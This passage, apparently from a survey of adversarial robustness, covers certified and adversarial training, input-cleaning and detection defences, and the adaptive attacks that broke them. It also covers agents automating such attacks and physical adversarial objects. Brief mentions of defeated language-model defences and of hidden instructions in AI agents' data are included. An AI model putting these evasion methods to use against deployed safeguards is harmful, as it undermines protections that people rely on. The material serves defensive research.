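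| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 54.3% | 77.1% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 29.5% | 60.0% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 13.1% | 60.0% |

The result at a radius of 0.5 was 14 points above the previous best. At a radius of 3.0, however, an earlier method had certified 23.4%. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues certified 79.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, after training the classifier further on denoised images. Some of the improvement comes from a larger model and more data rather than from denoising, because their ImageNet system has 857 million parameters and uses extra training data, while Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50.

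The larger models also make certification slower. On CIFAR-10, the system processes 825 noisy copies a second, so 100,000 copies take about two minutes. On ImageNet, each copy takes a reported 1.5 seconds, so 10,000 copies take more than four hours.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the perturbations in its definition. For an ImageNet picture, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows every value to change by only about 0.33/255 if they all change by the same amount. Verifiers can handle some changes that small norm balls leave out, such as rotations, if someone can write them as constraints, but usually only when the changes are very small. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties in a set of problems about camera movement, but the movements were as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

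A certificate also applies to only one input. A certified accuracy of 66% on test images doesn't show whether the next photograph is safe, so that photograph needs its own proof. Certified radii can vary widely between images, and they were much smaller for Jung and Szyller's mislabelled canaries. The certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same, which helps only if that answer was correct.

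For text, the set of inputs to check is hard to define. In another set of competition problems, the designers rewrote sentences without changing their meaning and used a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. They drew the smallest box around the versions of each original sentence, and the verifier had to prove that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A new paraphrase may fall outside its box, where the proof doesn't apply, and a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces.

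Rounding can invalidate a mathematically correct proof. Most verifiers model networks in exact real arithmetic, but networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which has limited precision. In 32-bit floating point, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different scores on two computers that add numbers in different orders.

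Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack verified networks. They looked for images that an exact verifier could only just prove safe, then searched for perturbations close to the edge of the budget. Some of these changed the network's classification when it ran on a computer, although the verifier had certified that none could. They also built networks for which a verifier based on bounds gives wrong results. A proof with a comfortable margin is much less likely to fail because of rounding errors, unless someone has designed the network to amplify them.

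Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that their solver couldn't guarantee correct results, because it also used floating-point arithmetic. Exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated the equations if it exceeded one millionth. This makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

The 2026 competition tightened its rules for similar reasons. Earlier editions had accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the permitted input range, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for disproving it. The organisers now require the input to stay strictly within the range, and they run the network on it in a fixed software environment. If the output misses the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets its points,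 but the counterexample doesn't count against a tool that claims a proof. One entrant, PyRAT, can account for rounding errors when it runs on an ordinary processor.

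## Training on adversarial examples

Certified training lowers a bound on the loss that covers every perturbation in the budget. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst perturbation that an attack can find. It gives no guarantee, because the attack may miss a worse one, but the resulting networks are usually much more accurate. Mądry and colleagues (2017) wrote its aim as

min over θ of E[ max L(x + δ, y; θ), taken over all δ in Δ ],

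where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's.

Each training step works on the two problems in turn. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use these settings for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255:

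1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten PGD steps of 2/255 to raise the loss.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and adjust the weights once to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. Discard the altered images and attack the next batch using the new weights.

The attack has to run afresh each time because the decision boundary moves whenever the weights change.

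### TRADES and MART

TRADES splits a network's robust error into two parts: images it gets wrong without any attack, and images it gets right until an attack changes the answer. Its loss has a term for each:

L(x, y) + β · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the second list departs from the first. Suppose a network with two classes gives the correct one a probability of 0.9, and an attack lowers it to 0.6. Standard adversarial training calculates its loss from the 0.6 alone, which gives 0.51. TRADES adds the ordinary loss on the original input, 0.11, to β times the KL divergence, 0.23, which gives 1.24 when β = 5.

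Raising β doesn't always make a model more robust, even though it should do so in exchange for lower accuracy on unchanged images. When Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, but robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% for β = 3 and then fell to 70.7%.

MART gives more weight to images that the network is less likely to classify correctly. It multiplies the KL term by 1 minus the correct class's probability on the unchanged image, so a probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 0.1 and a probability of 0.3 gives 0.7. It also penalises the probability of the most likely wrong class on the altered image. In tests by Liu and colleagues, MART beat standard adversarial training by 8.1 points under PGD but by only 2.6 under the Carlini and Wagner attack, so PGD's weakness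 accounted for much of its apparent advantage.

### Sudden collapse and slow decline

The ten attack steps take most of the computation, so replacing them with a single FGSM step makes training faster. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that single-step training made ImageNet models resistant to single-step attacks. But the models sometimes classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones, because FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label and the models had learned to exploit regularities in the perturbation. Kurakin and colleagues call this effect label leaking.

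Single-step training can also work for many passes through the data and then fail within one. Accuracy under FGSM stays high or even rises, while accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero. The usual explanation is that the network's scores become curved. FGSM tests only one point per image, at the edge of the budget, so the network can lower its training loss by curving its scores to classify that point correctly, even if errors remain elsewhere. The two-input classifier that withstood FGSM but not PGD has scores curved in this way. Once this happens, FGSM finds few errors, so training gets little signal to correct the curvature.

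The collapse can be avoided. *Auto-ART* (2026) gives a RobustBench score of 43.21% for a fast single-step model from 2020. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues used one attack step for a long first stage of training and three for a short second stage. Their ImageNet model reached a robust accuracy of 52.5% under PGD, the same as when they used three steps throughout.

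Robust overfitting develops more slowly and also affects multi-step training. In an example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a ResNet-18's robust test accuracy peaked just after the first learning-rate cut, at epoch 100, and then fell as training continued. A common remedy is to set aside some training images, attack them after every epoch and keep the version of the network that does best against these attacks. More training data also helps.

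### More data and larger models

In 2019, a WideResNet with 28 layers reached a robust accuracy of 59.53% on CIFAR-10 with extra unlabelled photographs, according to RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table. By 2020, a 70-layer version had reached 65.87%. Researchers then began adding images from generative models to the training data. With 100 million of these images, a much smaller ResNet-18 reached 58.50% in 2021, and better diffusion models helped a large network reach 70.69% in 2023.

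Wu and colleagues found that adding generated images to the training data made a vision transformer much more robust. When trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, it had a robust accuracy of 56.9% under a 40-step PGD attack and classified 77.2% of clean images correctly. When nine out of ten training images were generated, these figures rose to 73.8% and 94.4%. Training on generated images alone did almost as well. Larger models and longer training also helped. Under AutoAttack, the smaller of two transformers had a robust accuracy of 71.3% after 2,000 epochs, and the larger one had 75.0% after 10,000.

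Bartoldson and colleagues measured these effects systematically. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images of varying quality, and fitted the test loss with

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. (The exponents are unrelated to the step size and the TRADES weight.) E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Both B and E rise as image quality falls. With good images, the best use of extra computation was to increase N and D at about the same rate.

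By this rule, the previous record holder was too large for its training data. It scored 70.69%, while a network with less than a third as many parameters scored 71.59% with the same training computation. With more computation, the team set a new record of 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images.

The fitted law also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with perfect generated images and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 700 million times as many as the record model used. Extrapolating that far is very uncertain, and the law covers only WideResNets trained in one way. The prediction is stronger evidence that scaling this method is impractical than that 90% is a true limit.

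### When the attack changes the picture

To find out why some error might remain, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled their best model. Three members of the team correctly classified about 64% of them on average. If people got the other 7,371 right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. That assumption is generous, and the agreement may be partly coincidence.

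The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of four judges (the three people and GPT-4) named its class, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, for example because a horse now looked like another animal.

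A perturbation within the 8/255 budget can therefore change the correct answer, although the usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that it doesn't. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49%. This revised score is biased upward, because the team looked for invalid images only among the model's failures. Three judges from one team are also too few to establish the exact share of invalid images.

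Robust models can share some mistakes with people without seeing as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust ImageNet models disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each model in a disagreeing pair matched people about half of the time, largely because any answer a person chose agreed with exactly one of the two models. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models, which agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

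### The best scores

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modify networks after adversarial training. For each channel of a layer, they measure the mean and standard deviation over the training set, then replace any value close to the mean with the mean itself. This blocks small variations that carry little information about the class but that an attacker could exploit. According to *VanillaBench*, RobustBench's leading models in July 2026 all came from this work.

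The table includes these leaders and two other models, all tested with AutoAttack.

| Data, norm and budget | Model | Year | Unchanged images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Amini and colleagues, WideResNet | 2024 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, vision transformer | 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Amini and colleagues, WideResNet | 2024 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
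| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Amini and colleagues, Swin transformer | 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, vision transformer | 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

MeanSparse raised the record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.71% to 75.28%, and that of the leading ImageNet model from 59.56% to 62.12%. Because its filter has a slope of zero near the mean, some of the gain may come from obstructing gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack partly guards against this by including Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients.

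The higher ImageNet score needed far more data. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. To reduce the computation, they used small images and weak attacks for most of the training. Training still took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best model, but would have taken about 250 times as much with full-size images and strong attacks throughout.

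### What the protection costs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Suppose that a forward pass takes roughly 1 unit of compute, and that computing the gradients for the activations and for the weights takes roughly 1 unit each, so an ordinary step takes 3. Each attack step takes 2 units because it doesn't need the weight gradients, so ten take 20. TRADES also needs 1 unit for a forward pass to get the original probabilities and 6 to train on both the original and the altered image, which brings the total to 27, nine times the ordinary 3.

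Robust models are also less accurate on unchanged images. *VanillaBench* compares them with ordinary models of the same design where published figures exist. On average, the robust models' accuracy was lower by 4.0 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 training and 7.9 with ℓ∞ training, by 8.5 points on ImageNet, and by 14.0 points on CIFAR-100.

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that this trade-off is inherent, not a result of poor training. The two Gaussian features used earlier to illustrate fragile patterns show how that can happen. If an attacker can shift either feature by 0.2, a classifier that uses only the first falls from 84% to 79% accuracy, and one that uses only the second falls from 98% to 2%. No training method can avoid the trade-off with this data, because a classifier needs the second feature to reach 98%, and relying on that feature makes it fragile.

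It is less clear whether the same trade-off is unavoidable for real photographs. *VanillaBench* cites replies arguing that a better definition of robustness, or better training, can reconcile accuracy with robustness. One method combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one and comes within 4.3 points of the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. More data and larger models have also raised ordinary and robust accuracy together, as in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. The evidence supports a trade-off for a given network and training set, but it does not show that a given gain in robustness always lowers accuracy by the same amount.

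Adversarial training also protects less well against changes measured in a different norm from the one used in training. Wang and colleagues report that a ConvNeXt trained on ℓ∞ changes scores 55.8% against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, its training budget, 44.7% against ℓ2 changes of up to 2, and 21.2% against ℓ1 changes of up to 75. Their own largest model, also trained only on ℓ∞ changes, scores 71.0%, 70.4% and 46.7%. The budgets aren't equally difficult, but the larger model is clearly better in all three norms.

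Network design also affects robustness. Singh, Croce and Hein (*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, 2023) replaced the layer that cuts an image into patches with a few convolutional layers. This improved robustness more against ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes than against the ℓ∞ changes used in training. A model can still fail against larger changes in the norm it was trained on. Durgule's network, trained at ε = 0.1, failed when the budget doubled.

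### Robustness without adversarial training

Habibi and colleagues try to avoid these drawbacks with oscillatory predictive learning. Each unit in their network is a pair of numbers that acts like an arrow of fixed length. Over several rounds, the image and neighbouring arrows turn each arrow, so the neighbours may correct a disturbance that affects only a few. Before training on labels, the network learns to predict its representation of one altered view of an image from another view of the same image.

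On CIFAR-10, the network classified 86.81% of clean images correctly and had a robust accuracy of 76.63% at 8/255. Robust accuracy was 64.98% with the arrows but without the prediction stage. An ordinary ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of about 0% with or without the prediction stage. Training took about 1/358 of the computation that Bartoldson and colleagues needed for their record.

The attacks were weaker than those used for the leaderboard scores. Because the arrows start in random directions, Habibi and colleagues used the version of AutoAttack for randomised models, which runs two APGD attacks but omits FAB and Square Attack. They ran Square Attack separately, and it lowered accuracy only to 81.81%. But adversarial examples made on an ordinary ResNet-50 lowered it to 70.59%. An attacker who knows the whole model could also use those examples, so the main test missed many errors. The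 true robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%, below that of the best adversarially trained models, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower it further.

The method is also hard to set up reliably. With four numbers per arrow instead of two, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. Two runs listed with identical settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%. A variant with a fixed starting state scored 76.81% in the team's usual test. Because this variant always gives the same output for the same image, the full AutoAttack could be run on it without averaging over random states.

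## Defences that clean, detect or randomise inputs

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy on unchanged images, so many researchers have looked for defences that leave the network mostly as it is. These defences clean each image before classification, reject suspicious images or add randomness. They often did well against existing attacks, but most of those tested in the two best-known re-evaluations gave little protection once attackers took the defence into account.

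### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed training two networks of the same design. The first divides its logits by a temperature T, such as 100, before the softmax, which spreads probability more evenly across the classes. The second learns to reproduce these probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature. After training, T returns to 1.

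Defensive distillation cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. It shrank the gradients that the attack relied on by a factor of 10³⁰. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the method also stopped FGSM.

The tiny gradients were a reason to doubt these results. A network trained at T = 100 needs a logit margin of 500 to produce the probabilities that a margin of 5 would normally give. When T returns to 1, the margin is still 500, and the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. With two classes, a margin of 69 already shrinks the gradient by a factor of 10³⁰. But dividing every logit by the same number never changes which one is largest, so resetting T does not move the decision boundary.

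In the same month, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, reduced the logits again inside the attack and made two other minor changes. On MNIST, the modified attack made the network assign the chosen wrong class to 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. A month later, they published stronger attacks that succeeded every time. They also broke the defence by transferring high-confidence adversarial examples to the distilled network.

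### Three causes of gradient masking

Defensive distillation is a case of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) identified three ways a defence's design can cause gradient masking.

| Cause | How it arises | The attacker's remedy |
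|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | A stage such as rounding has no useful slope, or numerical errors make the slope wrong | Use a smooth stand-in for that stage when computing gradients |
| Stochastic gradients | The defence makes random choices, so the gradient for one choice is a poor guide to the others | Average the gradient over several random choices |
| Vanishing or exploding gradients | The defence processes the image in a long loop, which acts like an extremely deep network | Use a stand-in for the loop, or search over a different variable |

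The smooth stand-in is BPDA, which Pintor and colleagues used against JPEG compression. If a classifier f receives a cleaned image g(x), and the cleaning step g changes the image only slightly, the attacker can treat the slope of g as 1:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(u), evaluated at u = g(x).

If g changes the image too much for this, the attacker can write a differentiable function that approximates g and use its gradient instead. The attacker uses this approximation only in the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used one in the forward pass too, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. BPDA often needs extra steps because each gradient is slightly wrong.

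Gradient-based attacks need a smooth stand-in for thermometer encoding, a defence for CIFAR-10. The defence replaces each pixel value with a row of bits, one per threshold, and sets a bit to 1 if the value exceeds its threshold. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 changes nothing, so the slope is zero, but raising it to 0.71 flips a bit. Athalye and colleagues replaced these jumps with gradual ramps in the backward pass. At a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, their attack reduced robust accuracy to 0%, from the 50% that the designers had reported.

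The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under attack. The new attack lowered this to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training without the encoding. The encoding had made the network less robust because the attack used in training was too weak to find many of the errors.

### Cleaning the image

One group tested five transformations on ImageNet: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colours, JPEG compression, deleting random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and rebuilding the picture from patches of clean images. The best kept accuracy above 60% under attack, and the group attributed much of this to randomness that the attacker couldn't see. Athalye and colleagues averaged over the random choices and used BPDA for the non-differentiable stages. Their attack lowered accuracy to 0% and made the model predict their chosen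 class every time.

Purification uses a generative model of natural images to remove the perturbation. PixelDefend searches near the input for the image to which its model assigns the highest probability. Its designers reported a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10 and dismissed attacks on the whole system because gradients vanish in the long search. BPDA, which does not need to differentiate the search, lowered accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust.

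Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST, uses a generator G that turns a short list of numbers, z, into a picture. The defence replaces each input with the closest picture G can produce. An attacker can search over z for a picture G(z) that looks like the original digit but gets the wrong label. If the defence always found the closest picture, it would leave G(z) unchanged. In practice it finds the closest picture only approximately, so the attack sometimes fails. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images.

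DiffPure, from 2022, adds noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise in many steps. Carlini and colleagues used similar denoising to certify robustness, but DiffPure provides no certificate. The long chain of steps and the random noise both make gradients hard to compute. Later evaluations with better gradients found that the first tests had overstated DiffPure's robustness.

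*DiffHammer* (2024) raises another problem. An attacker can submit the same image repeatedly and get a new random result each time. If purification fails independently on 10% of tries, ten submissions give the attacker a 65% chance of at least one success.

### Adding randomness

A simpler random defence for ImageNet enlarges each 299 by 299 image to a random size and places it at a random position in a 331 by 331 frame, which allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of these combinations and reduced accuracy to 32.8%. They called an attack on a much larger set "computationally impossible".

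Athalye and colleagues drew new combinations throughout the search, without needing to try them all, and averaged their gradients so that the perturbation couldn't depend on a few particular positions. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off neurons, with probabilities that depend on how active they are. Its designers tested it against an attack that took one gradient step, using one random choice of neurons. A later attack averaged ten gradients at each step and corrected a division by numbers close to zero, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Unlike randomised smoothing, these random defences do not guarantee robustness.

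### Detecting adversarial examples

A detector rejects suspicious images instead of classifying them correctly. One detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure based on an input's distances to its neighbours. Athalye and colleagues found that it missed high-confidence adversarial examples, even when the attacker had targeted only the original classifier. The designers said they had not meant it as a defence. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detection methods in a 2017 paper.

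An attacker who knows about a detector has to fool the classifier and the detector with the same image. Searching for the image with the highest sum of two scores, one for each model, can produce an image that fools only one of them. Suppose a positive score means the model is fooled, and one altered image scores 5 against the classifier and −1 against the detector, while another scores 1 against both. The sums are 4 and 2, so the search picks the first image, which the detector will reject. Maximising the smaller of each image's two scores avoids this, because those are −1 and 1, so the search picks the second image.

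*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes another approach that works against many detectors. The attacker chooses an ordinary image from a different class and alters the input until an inner layer of the network represents both in nearly the same way. A detector that uses that layer's features then receives nearly the same values as it would for the ordinary image.

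### Attacking the attack

*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (Morimoto, Morita and Ono, 2026) describes a method that tries to recover the correct label after a detector has flagged an image. Many attacks stop just across the decision boundary. If an attacked image of a cat scores 6.1 for "dog" and 6.0 for "cat", a tiny step that makes "dog" less likely will probably bring back "cat". The method therefore attacks the flagged image again, moving it away from its current class until the label changes, and assumes the new label is the original one.

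The tests used 1,000 adversarial examples for each combination of three image datasets and seven attacks. When attacks could produce any wrong class, the method restored the correct label at least 91% of the time. It did much worse on one-step attacks aimed at the third-, fourth- or fifth-ranked class, where it succeeded 12 to 39% of the time. Those examples were often far from the decision boundary, or had a different wrong class between them and the correct one.

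Morimoto and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack, so the high success rates don't show that the method would withstand one. The weak results for targeted FGSM don't show that it would fail, either, because on CIFAR-10 those perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 6 to 9, well beyond the usual limits. The multi-step examples that the method corrected on CIFAR-10 had an average length of only about 0.27, compared with 1.74 for a change of 8/255 in every value. An obvious adaptive attack would use the rest of the budget to move further from the boundary, or towards a place where the nearest boundary leads to another wrong class.

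### How many defences fell

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine uncertified defences presented as resistant to white-box attacks at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking, and the researchers reported that six of these failed completely and one partially.

| Method | Data | Cause of masking | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 0% |
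| Input transformations | ImageNet | Shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | Shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 47% |
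| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | None | 15% |

The two methods that do not rely on masking both train on adversarial examples, and the new attacks did not contradict the claims made for either method. The 15% figure is for a budget of only 0.015, and that method's designers had claimed only 16%.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences published at ICLR and two other leading conferences, and got past them all. Most were no more robust than an undefended network. Nearly all the designers had tried adaptive attacks, but they often reused one that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The successful attacks needed no new techniques and were consistently simpler than the designers' own. The researchers picked defences to illustrate different ideas, so their result can't be used to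 estimate the failure rate for all published defences. But they reported every defence they had selected, and the designers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked.

One of the thirteen defences deliberately masks gradients by keeping only the k largest activations in each layer and setting the others to zero. With k = 1, activations of 3.0 and 2.9 become 3.0 and 0. If a slight change to the image raises the second to 3.1, they become 0 and 3.1. The output jumps so often that its gradient is of little use to an attacker, but this is not evidence that errors are rare.

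*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports the same pattern for language models, where none of 12 defences withstood strong adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences against malicious instructions hidden in the data that AI agents read, and found that some still gave protection, especially those built into the overall system design.

### A checklist for testing a defence

The failures suggest these checks:

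- State the norm, the budget, the claimed accuracy and what the attacker knows.
- Attack the complete defence, including any preprocessing. If it has many parts, find the one or two that matter most.
- Choose a loss that is higher only when the attack is closer to succeeding.
- Run long attacks of several kinds, including some without gradients, and count an image as robust only if all of them fail.
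- Compare any combination with adversarial training against adversarial training alone.
- Design a new attack whenever the defence changes.
- Look for the five signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list: one step works better than many, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, unlimited perturbations don't always succeed, random sampling finds errors that gradients miss, or a larger budget doesn't help.

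Habibi and colleagues' oscillatory network shows one of these signs, since examples made on another network fooled it more often than the main white-box attack did. A defence can also mask gradients without showing any of them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers have started to treat the five signs as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that inject noise.

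### Automating the break

Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how far AI agents could do this work. An agent can receive a defence's paper and code, along with 1,000 images, and must write an attack that stays within a fixed budget. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 87% of exercise-style defences, which are published ideas rewritten as clean teaching code, but only 37% of defences in their real research code. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke nearly as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences.

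The preprint, by Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), describes 24 exercises and 51 real implementations. A defence counts as broken if the attack cuts its accuracy to below half its accuracy on clean images. This rule misses some important failures. For example, if a defence has a clean accuracy of 90% and a claimed robust accuracy of 80%, an attack that lowers its robust accuracy to 50% doesn't count as a break.

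The preprint's best agent on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defences. It got 31 to run in the required form, made 22 differentiable, and produced a working one-step attack on 13. So 29 of its 40 failures came before it had a gradient to use. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the old first version of the TensorFlow software library. The best agent never found the right fix when a defence masked its gradients, so old code was not the only obstacle.

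These results are for models available by 2025, and later agents may do much better. In *Claudini*, agents' attacks on language models beat more than 30 existing methods. The paper argues that every new defence should be tested against at least this kind of automated search.

A more recent test of agents is much easier. Eniolade (2026), in *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, gave agents pseudocode for four attacks on small medical prediction models and checked whether their numbers matched a reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each succeeded in all 18 runs. This shows that the agents can carry out a written procedure, but they didn't have to work out how to break a defence. Some of the reference scores may also be misleading. Two of the prediction models got a perfect robustness score against attacks that used gradients borrowed from a simpler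 model, and Eniolade acknowledges that those gradients may have been useless.

### Do partial defences raise the attacker's cost?

Athalye and colleagues reject the time an attack takes as a measure of robustness, although someone defending these methods could argue that slowing attacks is worthwhile even if it doesn't stop them. If an attack takes ten seconds instead of one but still succeeds, the model is no more robust.

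A white-box attacker usually has to do little extra work. Averaging ten gradients makes each step take ten times as much computation, but 100 such steps still take only 1,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes. The attack has to be designed only once, since the same code works on other images. In the *AutoAdvExBench* preprint, an attempt on one defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, depending on the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 an attempt and had a 13% success rate on real defences, so each one it broke cost about $4.

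Hiding a model's output probabilities is a stronger defence when the attacker has to pay for queries or risks being banned. At $2.40 per 1,000 queries, it raises the median cost of the NES attack from $28 to about $6,500 per image. Better attacks can erode this advantage. HopSkipJump's 20,000 label-only queries would cost $48, although that attack could cause any error and did not have to produce a chosen one.

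Detectors can also reject clean images. In one of Morimoto and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, a detector combined with their method gave the correct label for 88.7% of adversarial examples on average, but wrongly flagged 13.4% of clean images. Assuming that every attack would otherwise succeed, the combination is worth using only if more than about 13% of inputs are attacks, by the rule Ian Goodfellow suggested for choosing a defence. If an adaptive attack cut the share of adversarial examples labelled correctly to 20%, that threshold would rise to 40%.

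## Attacks on physical objects and deployed systems

Most of the attacks and defences so far deal with image files. A pattern on a real object also has to keep working after it is printed, when the surroundings change and when a camera photographs it.

### What a printed pattern has to survive

Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and the printed colours vary between copies. An error of 10 in a printed value, on a scale of 0 to 255, is larger than the usual perturbation budget of 8/255. Sunlight or shade then changes the brightness and tint, and the camera adds noise.

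A camera captures less detail of an object that is farther away. Suppose a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills 75 pixels of a camera's image at 10 metres. At 30 metres it fills only 25, so each pixel averages a 3-centimetre square of the sign, and a pattern of 1-centimetre dots blurs into a flat colour. Viewing the sign from 60 degrees to one side also halves its apparent width.

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio found that adversarial examples could still work after being printed and photographed with a phone, but they held the phone almost directly in front of the page. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites later tests in which such examples often stopped working after small changes in viewpoint.

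### Optimising over many views

Athalye and colleagues built the changing conditions into the search, a method they named expectation over transformation (EOT). Let x be the object's original surface pattern and x′ the altered one. Let g(x′) be the picture that the network receives under one set of conditions, such as a particular angle, distance and light. A white-box attacker looks for the x′ that maximises

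E[ log P(c | g(x′)) − λ‖LAB(g(x′)) − LAB(g(x))‖₂ ],

where c is the class the attacker wants and E is the average over randomly chosen conditions g. The second term keeps the change hard to see. It measures colour differences in LAB, a system in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people, and λ sets how much they count.

Suppose pattern A gives the target class a probability of 99% from the front and 1% from the side, while pattern B gives it 60% from both. An attack optimised only for the front view would select A. EOT maximises the average log-probability across views, which is −2.3 for A and −0.5 for B, so it selects B, which fools the network from both directions.

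For three-dimensional objects, the attack estimates the average from 40 simulated views at each step, at least eight of them new. Once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of the surface colours x′ plus a constant, so the whole picture is Mx′ + b, where the matrix M gives the weight of each surface point in each pixel. This makes the gradient easy to compute.

To make real objects, Athalye and colleagues added camera noise, lighting changes and printing errors to the simulation, then 3D-printed a turtle with the resulting pattern. They photographed it 100 times from many viewpoints. Inception v3 labelled it a "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it a turtle in two. It always labelled an unaltered print correctly. A baseball designed to be labelled "espresso" received that label in 59 photographs and the correct one in ten.

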